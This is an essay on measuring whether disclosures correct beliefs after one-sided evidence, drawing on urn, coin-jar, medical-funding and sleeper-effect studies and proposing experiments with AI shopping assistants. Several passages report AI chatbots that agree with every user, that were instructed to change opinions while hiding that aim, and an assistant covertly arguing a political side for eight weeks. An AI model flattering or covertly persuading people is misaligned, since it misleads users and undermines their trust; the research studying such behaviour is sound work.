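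### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change to the warning experiment would make the warning more effective.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| People never work out the discount | Ask users to write down what the other person would say | The warning lowers belief in having been right much more when users do this exercise |
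| People think only others are swayed | Replace the general warning with a count from the user's own chat, such as agreement in eight replies out of eight | The personal count works where the general warning does not |
| The influence is emotional | Make the chatbot warm or matter-of-fact while it presents the same one-sided points | The warning works with the matter-of-fact chatbot but not with the warm one |
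| The measure is too coarse | Ask for probabilities about specific facts, such as whether the other person felt humiliated | The same warning changes these answers but not the rating from 1 to 7 |
| The warning creates too little skepticism | State the exact rule, that the chatbot sides with every user | Trust and conclusions both change much more |

The writing exercise needs a control group that does it without a warning, because thinking about the other person could make anyone less sure of being right. Only an additional benefit from combining the exercise with the warning would show that warned users had lacked the calculation. The personal count has a similar weakness, because it is more exact than the word "may" as well as more personal. A researcher could separate these two differences by giving some users the same count from a stranger's conversation. If the third-person effect is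 at work, users should respond less to the stranger's count than to their own.

All of these experiments should include a group that talks to an impartial chatbot, so that the researcher knows how much influence a warning could remove. She should ask users about the conflict before asking them to rate the chatbot, so that they do not adjust their answers about the conflict to fit their rating.

Unlike a real conflict, a written one can have an answer that a researcher can check. For their experiment with hypothetical conflicts, Cheng and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. A study could show participants such a post and a chatbot's defense of the writer, with or without a warning, and ask them to estimate the percentage of readers who voted against the writer. The researcher knows that percentage and can pay for accurate estimates.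 If a warned participant calls the chatbot biased but gives the same estimate as someone who saw no warning, she has not applied her skepticism to her conclusion.

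## How much of the needed correction a disclosure achieves

A participant who does apply her skepticism may apply too little or too much, so a disclosure that weakens the effect of one-sided information is not necessarily a success. Weakening the effect improves beliefs only until they reach the correct posterior, and further doubt makes them less accurate.

The correction share divides the distance that beliefs moved by the distance they needed to move:

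correction share = (undisclosed belief − disclosed belief) / (undisclosed belief − correct posterior)

Suppose people who see the persuader's A, but aren't told how he chose it, put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average. Others, who are told that he looked through ten balls first, answer 0.70. The correct posterior is 0.605, so the disclosure lowered the estimate by 0.12 when the needed correction was 0.215, a correction share of 0.12 / 0.215 = 0.56. If the informed group had ignored the A and answered 0.50, the share would be 0.32 / 0.215 = 1.49. A share above 1 means that people over-corrected, discounting more than the selection rule justifies. A negative share means that the disclosure moved beliefs in the wrong direction.

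If people who receive no disclosure take the evidence at face value, the correction share is 1 minus the informed group's neglect parameter. Often, though, some of them are already wary, so the same final beliefs reflect a smaller correction. If the uninformed group had averaged 0.75, a disclosure that brought beliefs to 0.70 would have a share of only 0.34 instead of 0.56, although the neglect parameter would still be 0.44. The share therefore measures the effect of the disclosure, while the neglect parameter measures the error that remains in people's beliefs. Enke's reminder about the missing draws cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, so it closed 40 percent of the gap.

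The share of the needed correction that a disclosure achieves is unreliable when there is little to correct. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.15 in their answers, the 95 percent confidence interval around a share of 0.56 runs from about 0.45 to 0.66. If the persuader had only two balls, the correct posterior would be 0.79, the needed correction would be about three percentage points, and the interval would run from below 0 to above 1.

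### A perfect average with nobody right

Suppose half the informed group ignore the disclosure and stay at 0.82, while the other half become so suspicious that they drop to 0.39. The average is then 0.605, which is the correct posterior, so the correction share is exactly 1. Yet everyone is still 0.215 away from the correct posterior, as they were before the disclosure. Under the binarized scoring rule, this error lowers each person's chance of winning the prize by 4.6 percentage points, the same as for someone who never heard about the ten balls.

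A researcher should report the average size of individual errors, regardless of direction, alongside the correction share. Some of that error comes from rounding and carelessness, which a matched control can estimate. A split among users is a realistic worry, since Enke's participants tended to correct either fully or not at all, even without a warning.

### A chatbot that reveals its instructions

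Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label that follows the EU's labeling duty and found that their chatbot was as persuasive with the label as without it. A third group of their 1,500 participants saw the same label with a longer notice. The notice began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

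Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points out of 100 with the longer notice, about half the rise with the label alone (13.1) or with no disclosure (12.6). The adjusted difference between the two disclosures was 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect had the same sign for all 60 policies. People who saw the longer notice also argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. These results are much stronger evidence that a disclosure changed people's inferences than the results from warning labels on sycophantic chatbots.

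Whether 6.3 points is too much or too little depends on how far the chatbot's arguments should have moved people, which nobody knows.

| Shift that the arguments justified | Correction share of the longer notice |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 |
| 6.3 points | 1.00 |
| 10 points | 2.42 |
| 15 points | −2.63 |

Each row is possible. The chatbot's instructions told it to lead with facts and research findings that the user was unlikely to know. Someone who learns three true and relevant facts may have good reason to change her attitude a little, even if she knows the speaker left out the other side. If the facts justified a 15-point change, people who saw no disclosure moved too little, and the notice widened the shortfall. The chatbot also did not draw on a fixed pool of arguments. Even if it had, attitudes to a policy depend partly on values, so two people with the same beliefs about its effects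 may rightly disagree about whether to support it.

The experiment had no chatbot that argued fairly, so it also cannot show whether people were correcting for one-sided arguments or ignoring the chatbot altogether. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend disclosing purpose as well as identity, and cite the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. Their results support the claim that such a notice reduces persuasion, but showing that it makes people better informed would require a question with a known answer.

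### Jars of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants how much money was in a jar. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators received an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate.

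In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and estimators knew this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimate exceeded the jar's true value. Estimators in only one of these two groups saw a note disclosing this conflict of interest, in large bold type under the suggestion. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
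|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested $7.10 more than they privately thought the jar was worth, compared with $3.32 more when the conflict was hidden. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

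Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough. On average, their estimates were $3.35 below the advice when they didn't know about the conflict and $6.02 below it when they did. Their discount grew by $2.67, while the advice rose by $4.00.

The average estimate was $16.81 without disclosure and $18.14 with it, against a true average of $18.16, yet individual errors were about 30 percent larger with disclosure. Estimators had not corrected for anything. People tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, and the more exaggerated advice that came with disclosure happened to pull the average up to the right place. The correction share is therefore misleading if the true average is the benchmark, because (16.81 − 18.14) / (16.81 − 18.16) = 0.99, which would mean almost perfect correction. If the benchmark is instead the $15.62 that advisers with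 no conflict privately estimated, the share is −1.1.

Neither figure properly measures how much of the needed correction the disclosure achieved, because the two groups of estimators received different advice. A jar's true value can also differ from the belief that a glimpse and a biased suggestion would justify. A researcher who knows the true value can pay estimators for accuracy and measure their errors, but to work out the justified belief, she must also know how advisers turn what they see into advice.

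A follow-up in Cain's dissertation avoided the problem with the jars by using the sale prices of local houses, which its 261 participants judged more accurately. Disclosure raised the average advice from about $236,000 to $255,000, for houses that had sold for $190,000 on average. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after the disclosure, but their earnings still fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

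Later experiments give conflicting results on how advisers react to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers could gain a reputation, face sanctions or recall a professional duty to their clients. They object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying, for instance by revealing afterwards that the advice was outside the range he knew was possible. This objection is especially strong for selective presentation, since someone who shows only true facts never has to lie. However, an AI assistant can exaggerate in response to a disclosure only if it has information about the disclosure or its operator changes its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot no information about which notice the user had seen.

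### Holding the advice fixed

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the task online with photographs of jars and prepared advice, which removed the advisers' reactions. The advice was taken from the averages in the original experiment, so a notice could change only how people used it. The errors below are distances from what the original advisers with no conflict of interest privately thought the jars were worth.

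| Advice | What people read about the adviser | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $9.76 |
| Unbiased | Gains from accuracy | $3.56 |
| Unbiased | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Unbiased | Gains from high estimates | $4.77 |
| Biased | Gains from high estimates | $6.49 |
| Biased | The same, plus the average size of the bias | $6.95 |

People in the last row learned that advice from advisers with this incentive was $7.68 too high on average. They could have done about as well as people with an unbiased adviser just by subtracting that amount. Some reported doing so, but others wrote that they had ignored the adviser. The average error did not improve, and the standard deviation of the errors rose from 3.28 to 4.79.

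The figure did not appear to help on average, but Robertson also counted how many people did at least as well as the median person whose adviser gained from accuracy. Adding the size of the bias to the disclosure raised this share from 11 to 21 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. Exact information may have helped people who knew how to use it and led others to discard advice that was still useful. The first row shows that even people with a biased adviser made much smaller errors than people who had no advice.

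### Distrust of fairly chosen facts

Blanket distrust occurs when a disclosure lowers belief in everything a source presents, including fairly chosen evidence. Robertson tested for this by attaching the conflict notice to unbiased advice. People who read the notice made errors $1.21 larger than people who read that the adviser gained from accuracy. He concludes that disclosure can drive people away from good advice.

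In the table, people who read nothing about the adviser made almost the same errors ($4.71) as those who read about a conflict ($4.77). This suggests that the warning added hardly any distrust to what people already felt, and that the $1.21 mostly reflects the benefit of reassurance. The study could not have shown this without the group that read nothing.

Disclosure did help when people received advice from both a biased and an unbiased adviser. Disclosing both advisers' incentives cut the average error from $3.97 to $2.75, even though the biased advice was more exaggerated in the disclosed version. Users who can compare an AI assistant's answer with an independent source may benefit in the same way.

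Doctors also show signs of blanket distrust. A team led by Aaron Kesselheim showed internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes him as saying that physicians marked down industry-funded research about as much when its quality was high as when it was low. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this concerned the researchers because they thought rigor should count for more than funding.

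An equal discount is not necessarily a mistake, because rigor protects against errors within a trial but doesn't stop a company from choosing which of its trials to publish. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized experiment with general practitioners, cites internal industry documents that reveal such selective reporting. It found no evidence that naming the funder or the conflict had a large effect on the doctors' confidence. A researcher would need to know how many trials went unpublished to say which doctors discounted correctly.

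Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, went further than most in asking whether readers discount by the right amount. They surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, and found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30 percent on average. They argue that this understates the discount, because readers who hear of no conflict already suspect one. By their count, about 60 percent of recent papers in a leading economics journal had some conflict. After allowing for this, they estimate that readers value a paper with a conflict less than half as much as one without.

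Barrios and colleagues then took the bias that an earlier study had found in central banks' research on their own policies, calculated how much it should reduce a reader's trust, and got a figure close to the reduction in their survey. This is encouraging, but it compares averages for one kind of conflict, so some readers may still discount far too much and others hardly at all. Their review of medical research suggests that a uniform discount would be wrong, because industry sponsorship multiplied the odds of a statistically significant result by 22.4 in observational studies but only by 1.3 in randomized trials.

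### A full test for an AI assistant

A researcher can measure the correction share and blanket distrust together if she controls the pool and the selection rule. Suppose ten vacuum cleaners each go through the same twelve tests. Four strong models pass ten tests each, two middling models pass six each, and four weak models pass two each. Participants learn these numbers. A computer picks one of the ten cleaners at random, and an AI assistant shows participants three of its test results. Participants then state the probability that the cleaner is strong. Before they see any results, that probability is 0.40.

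Software chooses the results, and the assistant presents them in fixed wording, so the selection rule is exact. Under random selection, the software draws three of the twelve results at random. Under one-sided selection, it shows a failure only if there are fewer than three passes to show. The researcher runs both rules many times in advance and uses only the runs that produced three passes, so every participant sees the same kind of screen. Dropping the other runs does not affect the correct posteriors, because they are already conditional on three passes being shown.

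With random selection, a strong model shows three passes with probability 120/220 = 0.545 and a middling one with probability 20/220 = 0.091. A weak model cannot show three. The correct posterior is

(4 × 0.545) / (4 × 0.545 + 2 × 0.091) = 0.92

With one-sided selection, all four strong models and both middling ones always show three passes, so the correct posterior is 4/6 = 0.67. The selected passes still carry some information because they rule out the weak models, and someone who disregarded them would stay at the prior of 0.40. The correct posterior should be well away from the prior, since otherwise people who ignored the passes would look like perfect reasoners. It also helps that none of the three values is 0.50, because unsure participants tend to drift towards it.

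Half of the participants under each rule see no disclosure. The rest read that the manufacturer pays for the assistant, and then read the rule. Both disclosures give the same reason for suspicion, but only the one-sided rule justifies a lower belief. The two groups without a disclosure see identical screens, so their answers should differ only by chance, and the researcher can combine them. Suppose their average belief is 0.85.

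| How people respond to the disclosure | Belief after random selection | Belief after one-sided selection | Correction share, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Not at all | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Targeted discounting, but too little | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Blanket distrust | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Disregarding the facts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

In a study with only one-sided selection, blanket distrust would receive a perfect score. The error is visible in the random condition, where participants' beliefs also fall to 0.67 when they should rise to 0.92. The most useful single comparison is between the two groups that read a disclosure, whose beliefs should differ by 0.26 but do not differ under blanket distrust. To see whether the same individuals make both mistakes, the researcher can have each participant judge a second cleaner under the other rule, and compare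 the groups using only the first answers.

A fifth group sees all twelve results. These participants can count the passes and should answer 0 or 1, but some will misread the screen or hedge. Suppose they average 0.95 for strong models and 0.05 for middling ones. Their average answer across the six models that could have produced three passes under the one-sided rule is then (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.65. This is a more realistic target than 0.67 because it includes the errors people make even when they see every result.

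A group of participants who read every review is essential when the pool consists of written reviews and no formula gives the correct posterior. A person who reasons correctly from selected facts should hold the belief she would hold, on average, after reading the rest. The researcher can therefore have this group read all the reviews of many products, then average their estimates over the products for which the assistant would have shown three favorable reviews. The accuracy of this benchmark depends on how well those participants judge the reviews.

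The researcher knows which cleaners are strong, so can pay participants using Healy's price list with a $10 prize. Answering 0.92 when 0.67 is correct would cost a participant about 33 cents on average, so it may be worth offering a larger prize to a few randomly chosen participants. The researcher can ask the same question again weeks later. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.20, the confidence interval for a correction share of one half would run from about one third to two thirds.

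While one group reads the exact rule, another could read the vague wording that companies tend to use, such as "Results may favor our partners". The target for the disclosure would still be 0.67, but a user who read only "may" could reason well and still miss the target, as with the sycophancy warning. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the missing correction a company could achieve with a clearer disclosure.

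## Whether the discount lasts

In almost all the experiments on disclosure, people reported their beliefs within minutes of seeing the information. But a shopper who reads today that an assistant picks favorable reviews may not buy a vacuum cleaner until next month. By then she may remember the review about dog hair on the stairs but not the disclosure above it. An immediate test may therefore overestimate how much she discounts the reviews when she buys.

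### Remembering the facts but not where they came from

A delayed test has to measure memory of the content, memory of the disclosure and present belief separately, because each can change without the others. To test memory of the content, a researcher can ask people to write down everything they remember and then pick the reviews they saw from a list that also includes new ones. To test memory of the disclosure, she can ask which rule the assistant followed. She also needs a group that saw no disclosure, because some people will claim to remember one anyway, as almost three in ten did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label experiment. To measure present belief, she repeats the original probability question under the same payment rule.

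These answers point to different remedies. Someone who has forgotten the disclosure may need only a reminder, but someone who remembers it and still takes the reviews at face value needs help working out what it implies. A third person may have forgotten the disclosure but still answer correctly because she remembers the conclusion she reached.

People can remember content well but remember its source poorly. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people produced ideas and texts with or without an AI chatbot. A week later they generally recognized what they had worked on, but they were worse at remembering where the ideas and texts had come from if they had used AI for any part of the work. They were also fairly confident when they were wrong, so asking people whether they are sure can't replace testing them. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes a related explanation of why repeated statements seem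 truer, which is that people remember a statement but not where they came across it, and may credit it to a better source.

### A steady average that hides a lost discount

Suppose two groups see the persuader's A, and one of them also reads that he looked through ten balls to find it. Everyone in the group without this disclosure answers 0.82. Everyone in the other group answers 0.66, most of the way to the correct posterior of 0.605. A month later, half of each group have forgotten the A and gone back to the prior of 0.50. Nobody remembers the disclosure, so those who still remember the A all answer 0.82.

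| | At once | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief without the disclosure | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Average belief with the disclosure | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average size of error with the disclosure | 0.055 | 0.16 |

The discount has vanished and the average error has nearly tripled, but a researcher who followed only the disclosure group would see no change in its average and might conclude that the discount had lasted. People in the other group have only forgotten the evidence, but if she followed that group alone, she might think they had started to discount on their own.

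A smaller difference between the groups does not prove that people forgot the disclosure, either. Suppose half of each group forgot the A, and everyone who remembered it also remembered the disclosure if they had seen one. Half of the disclosure group would then answer 0.66 and half 0.50, for an average of 0.58. The difference between the groups would shrink from 0.16 to 0.08, but only because the A had lost half its effect. The disclosure would still remove half of the remaining effect, as it did on the first day. The researcher should therefore compare the difference between the groups with the effect the evidence still has in the group without a disclosure.

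### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is a delayed increase in a message's influence, which occurs when people remember the message but forget their reason to doubt it. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported it in 1949 after showing American soldiers an army propaganda film. They measured opinions either five days or nine weeks later, and the difference between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who had not was larger after nine weeks.

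Hovland first thought that people forget an untrustworthy source. He and Walter Weiss tested this in 1951 and found that many participants could still name the source at the later test. They proposed instead that the source stays in memory but no longer comes to mind along with the message. In 1988, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues reported 17 experiments in which the effect appeared mostly when people learned the reason for doubt after the message. They argued that the message and the doubt act like two opposing communications, and that the one people receive first lasts longer.

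An absolute sleeper effect is a rise in agreement larger than any rise among people who never saw the message. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement merely holds up better among people who had a reason to doubt the message than among people who heard it from a trusted source. The steady average of 0.66 is a relative effect. Researchers also have to rule out a boomerang, in which people first move away from the position of a message they distrust and later drift back.

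*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports and found, on average, only the relative effect.

| What people received | Change in agreement over time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

The absolute effect did appear under certain conditions. When the reason for doubt came after the message, agreement rose by 0.24 to 0.26 if people had seen the message more than once, cared about its subject or already knew a lot about it. When the reason came first, agreement changed by between −0.06 and 0.02 under the same conditions. The effect was also larger when the doubt had almost cancelled the message's influence at first, and when fewer people could recall the doubt later, although only 11 data sets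 included a measure of recall.

Disclaimers saying that the message was wrong produced a rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Much of this difference may be due to timing, because the disclaimers always came at the end. When untrustworthy sources were named at the end, the rise was 0.09, which was not clearly different from zero.

Researchers long disputed whether the effect exists. In 1973, Noel Capon and James Hulbert reviewed the evidence and found it so unreliable that they advised researchers to accept that there was no effect. Thomas Cook and others replied that most experiments had not met the conditions for the effect, because either the message was too weak or the doubt did not reduce its influence. Kumkale and Albarracín's results support Cook, but there is also a simpler reason for the failures. The typical experiment had 27 people in the group with a reason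 for doubt, too few to detect a change of 0.20. But Kumkale and Albarracín's conclusions rest on the same small experiments, mostly with American students. The conditions that favored the effect also tended to occur together, so it is hard to say which mattered.

The finding on timing is the most useful one for disclosures. A banner above a chat appears before the chatbot's arguments, but a shopper might learn that the assistant was working for the manufacturer only after reading the reviews. The later disclosure is more likely to wear off so that belief rises. This does not make the banner better overall, because a disclosure that never changed anyone's mind has no effect that could wear off. None of these experiments had a correct posterior either. A person who rejects a message entirely because of its source, and later gives it some weight, may have become more accurate.

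### Corrections that fail from the start

Psychologists call it continued influence when people keep relying on a claim after learning that it is false. Unlike the sleeper effect, it can appear immediately, even in people who remember the correction, and it doesn't have to grow over time. It also concerns false claims, which people should disregard, while selectively presented facts are true and usually deserve some weight.

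*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) compared participants' estimates with an exact benchmark. The 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts' evaluations of a hypothetical company were positive. Before they saw any evidence, the best estimate was 50 percent. They then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it, and sometimes later learned that the recommendation was about a different company. In those cases the correct estimate was again 50 percent. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

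After participants learned that the recommendations were irrelevant, those without a story still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and those with a story moved them by 4.2 points. The stories had an effect even when participants knew before reading that the stories were about another company, but not when the researchers replaced them with neutral descriptions. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them, so asking users whether they have set a vivid example aside will miss some who are still influenced by it.

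These participants answered with the disclosure fresh in their minds, so forgetting cannot explain their errors. In an experiment on corrected news reports, however, *You don't have to tell a story!* found that corrections reduced people's reliance on the false claim less in a delayed test than in an immediate one. Scores on a memory test were also lower after the delay, at 0.62 compared with 0.81. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* notes that a reader may see the same article again without its warning label, for example when a friend sends it to her. Only a later test without the label can show whether the first warning still protects her.

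*The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests why timing may matter too. People who learn early that an informant is unreliable can take this into account as they form a picture of what happened. People who learn it late have already formed the picture and have to store the doubt separately. The experimenters therefore gave participants other tasks for 45 minutes before testing them, so that any temporary link between the picture and the doubt could fade.

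### Stories outlast statistics

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) provides the best evidence on how beliefs change overnight when people are paid for accuracy. Participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of a hypothetical product was positive. They did this for three products, knowing that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely before they saw any evidence. For one product they saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly drawn reviews were positive. For another they saw a single randomly drawn review with a story of six or seven sentences, such as a customer's account of stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third they saw no evidence. They answered immediately and again a day later, and the binarized scoring rule determined their chance of winning $30.

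| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Recalled the type of evidence and whether it was positive | 26.7% | 61.1% |

The effect of statistics faded by 73 percent in one day, and the effect of stories by 33 percent (32 percent in the version published in 2024). An immediate test would have found no problem, because the average shift after a statistic was close to the 22.0 points that Bayes' rule justified. A day later, only 7 percent of people could recall the exact statistic, and 1.5 percent mentioned the belief they had stated the day before. Most people evidently worked out a new conclusion from whatever they still remembered, rather than recalling their earlier one.

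The effect of statistics faded mainly because people confused them with other things they had seen or could not recall them at all. Among people who correctly recalled what kind of evidence they had seen and which way it pointed, stories and statistics had about equally lasting effects. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Asking participants to imagine a typical review when they saw a statistic made its effect last longer but did not change their immediate answers.

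A note about how an assistant selects reviews is more like the statistics than the stories. Suppose a vivid review raises a shopper's belief that a vacuum cleaner is good from 50 to 70 percent, and a dry note on selection lowers it to 55 percent, which is correct. If the review's effect fades by 32 percent overnight and the note's by 73 percent, the next day the review still adds 13.6 points but the note subtracts only 4, so her belief would rise to almost 60 percent without any new evidence.

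That calculation assumes that the review and the note fade independently. Graeber and colleagues attached their stories and statistics to different products, and people may remember a note better when it belongs to the same review. They also drew all their evidence at random, so nobody had to discount anything. Still, their results are a reason to worry about a standard "Sponsored" tag, which looks the same on every product and so is easy to confuse with other tags. A disclosure that prompts the shopper to picture one of the reviews the assistant left out might last longer. Showing her an actual bad review would be even more vivid, but it would add new evidence that someone would have to select.

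### Months after a conversation with an AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far of attitudes after conversations with AI. British participants had discussed policies with an AI or a human who argued for a set position, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

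Over shorter periods, more of the effect remains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect was still present after one month. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot's counterevidence caused a large, lasting drop in conspiracy beliefs. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), students who had discussed a misconception with a chatbot believed it less after ten days than students who had read a textbook passage. At a later follow-up, the difference was 8.1 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

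One small study provides weak evidence of a sleeper effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far about 50 people had moved toward a chatbot's position. Its index rose from 0.087 right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but it also rose from −0.020 to 0.030 for conversations on neutral subjects. The difference between the two kinds of conversation therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

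Persuasion may be weaker in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) had an assistant covertly argue for or against a universal basic income while people used it for other things. Over the eight weeks, only 44 percent of the group had any conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, so the effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up.

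These results cannot show whether people discount selectively presented arguments after a delay. A person whose attitude returns to where it started may have discounted the one-sided arguments, or may have forgotten facts that deserved some weight. A search found no follow-up studies that randomly assigned people to be told how an AI chose its arguments and then measured their beliefs after a delay.

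### Designing the delayed test

The search also found no study, with or without AI, that combined a correct posterior, payment for accurate beliefs, a disclosure and a delay. Musolff and colleagues came closest but had no delay, while Graeber and colleagues had a delay but no disclosure. A researcher could combine these existing parts using the urn or the vacuum cleaner tests.

She should randomly assign people to answer at once, only after a month, or at both times, and do this both with and without the disclosure. Answering at once can influence the later answer, just as stating a prior can. She can measure this influence by comparing the later answers of people who answer twice with the answers of those who answer only after a month.

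Dropout is the greatest threat to measuring whether the discount lasts. About 28 percent of the people whom Graeber and colleagues invited back did not complete the second survey, after a delay of just one day. Their comparison of stories with statistics still holds because each person saw both, but a disclosure usually goes to only some people, so those who return may differ between the groups. If 30 percent of a group are missing and the rest average 0.66, the full group's average could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.76. That range is wider than the correction from 0.82 to 0.605. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that people returned at similar rates after talking to an AI and to a human, and calculated the immediate effect from the same conversations they followed up. In the urn study, the researcher should also invite back the people who answered only immediately, so that she can limit both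 groups to people who returned.

Participants need to be paid for the later answer too, and they should not learn the urn's color before they give it. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, each answer had only a one-in-sixty chance of counting, so an answer 20 points from a participant's true belief cost her about two cents on average. If people know in advance that they will be paid for a later answer, they may take notes or rehearse. Graeber and colleagues told participants in advance and excluded anyone who admitted to writing the information down. A surprise follow-up would be closer to ordinary shopping, where customers are not told beforehand to memorize a disclosure.

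At the second test, the researcher should ask about the belief first, then the content, then the disclosure, because a question about the disclosure could remind people of it. She can also show the disclosure again to a random half of the group just before they answer. If this lowers their belief in red, they had remembered the evidence but not the reason to discount it. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953. In Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations when people were reminded of the untrustworthy source and rose by 0.11 when they were not, although the confidence intervals overlap.

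Another group could see the disclosure again partway through the month. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* used this design for messages that prepare people to resist misinformation. Tests took place after 0, 10 and 30 days, and some participants received the message again on day 10. An AI assistant could repeat the disclosure as a short notice the next time the user asks about vacuum cleaners.
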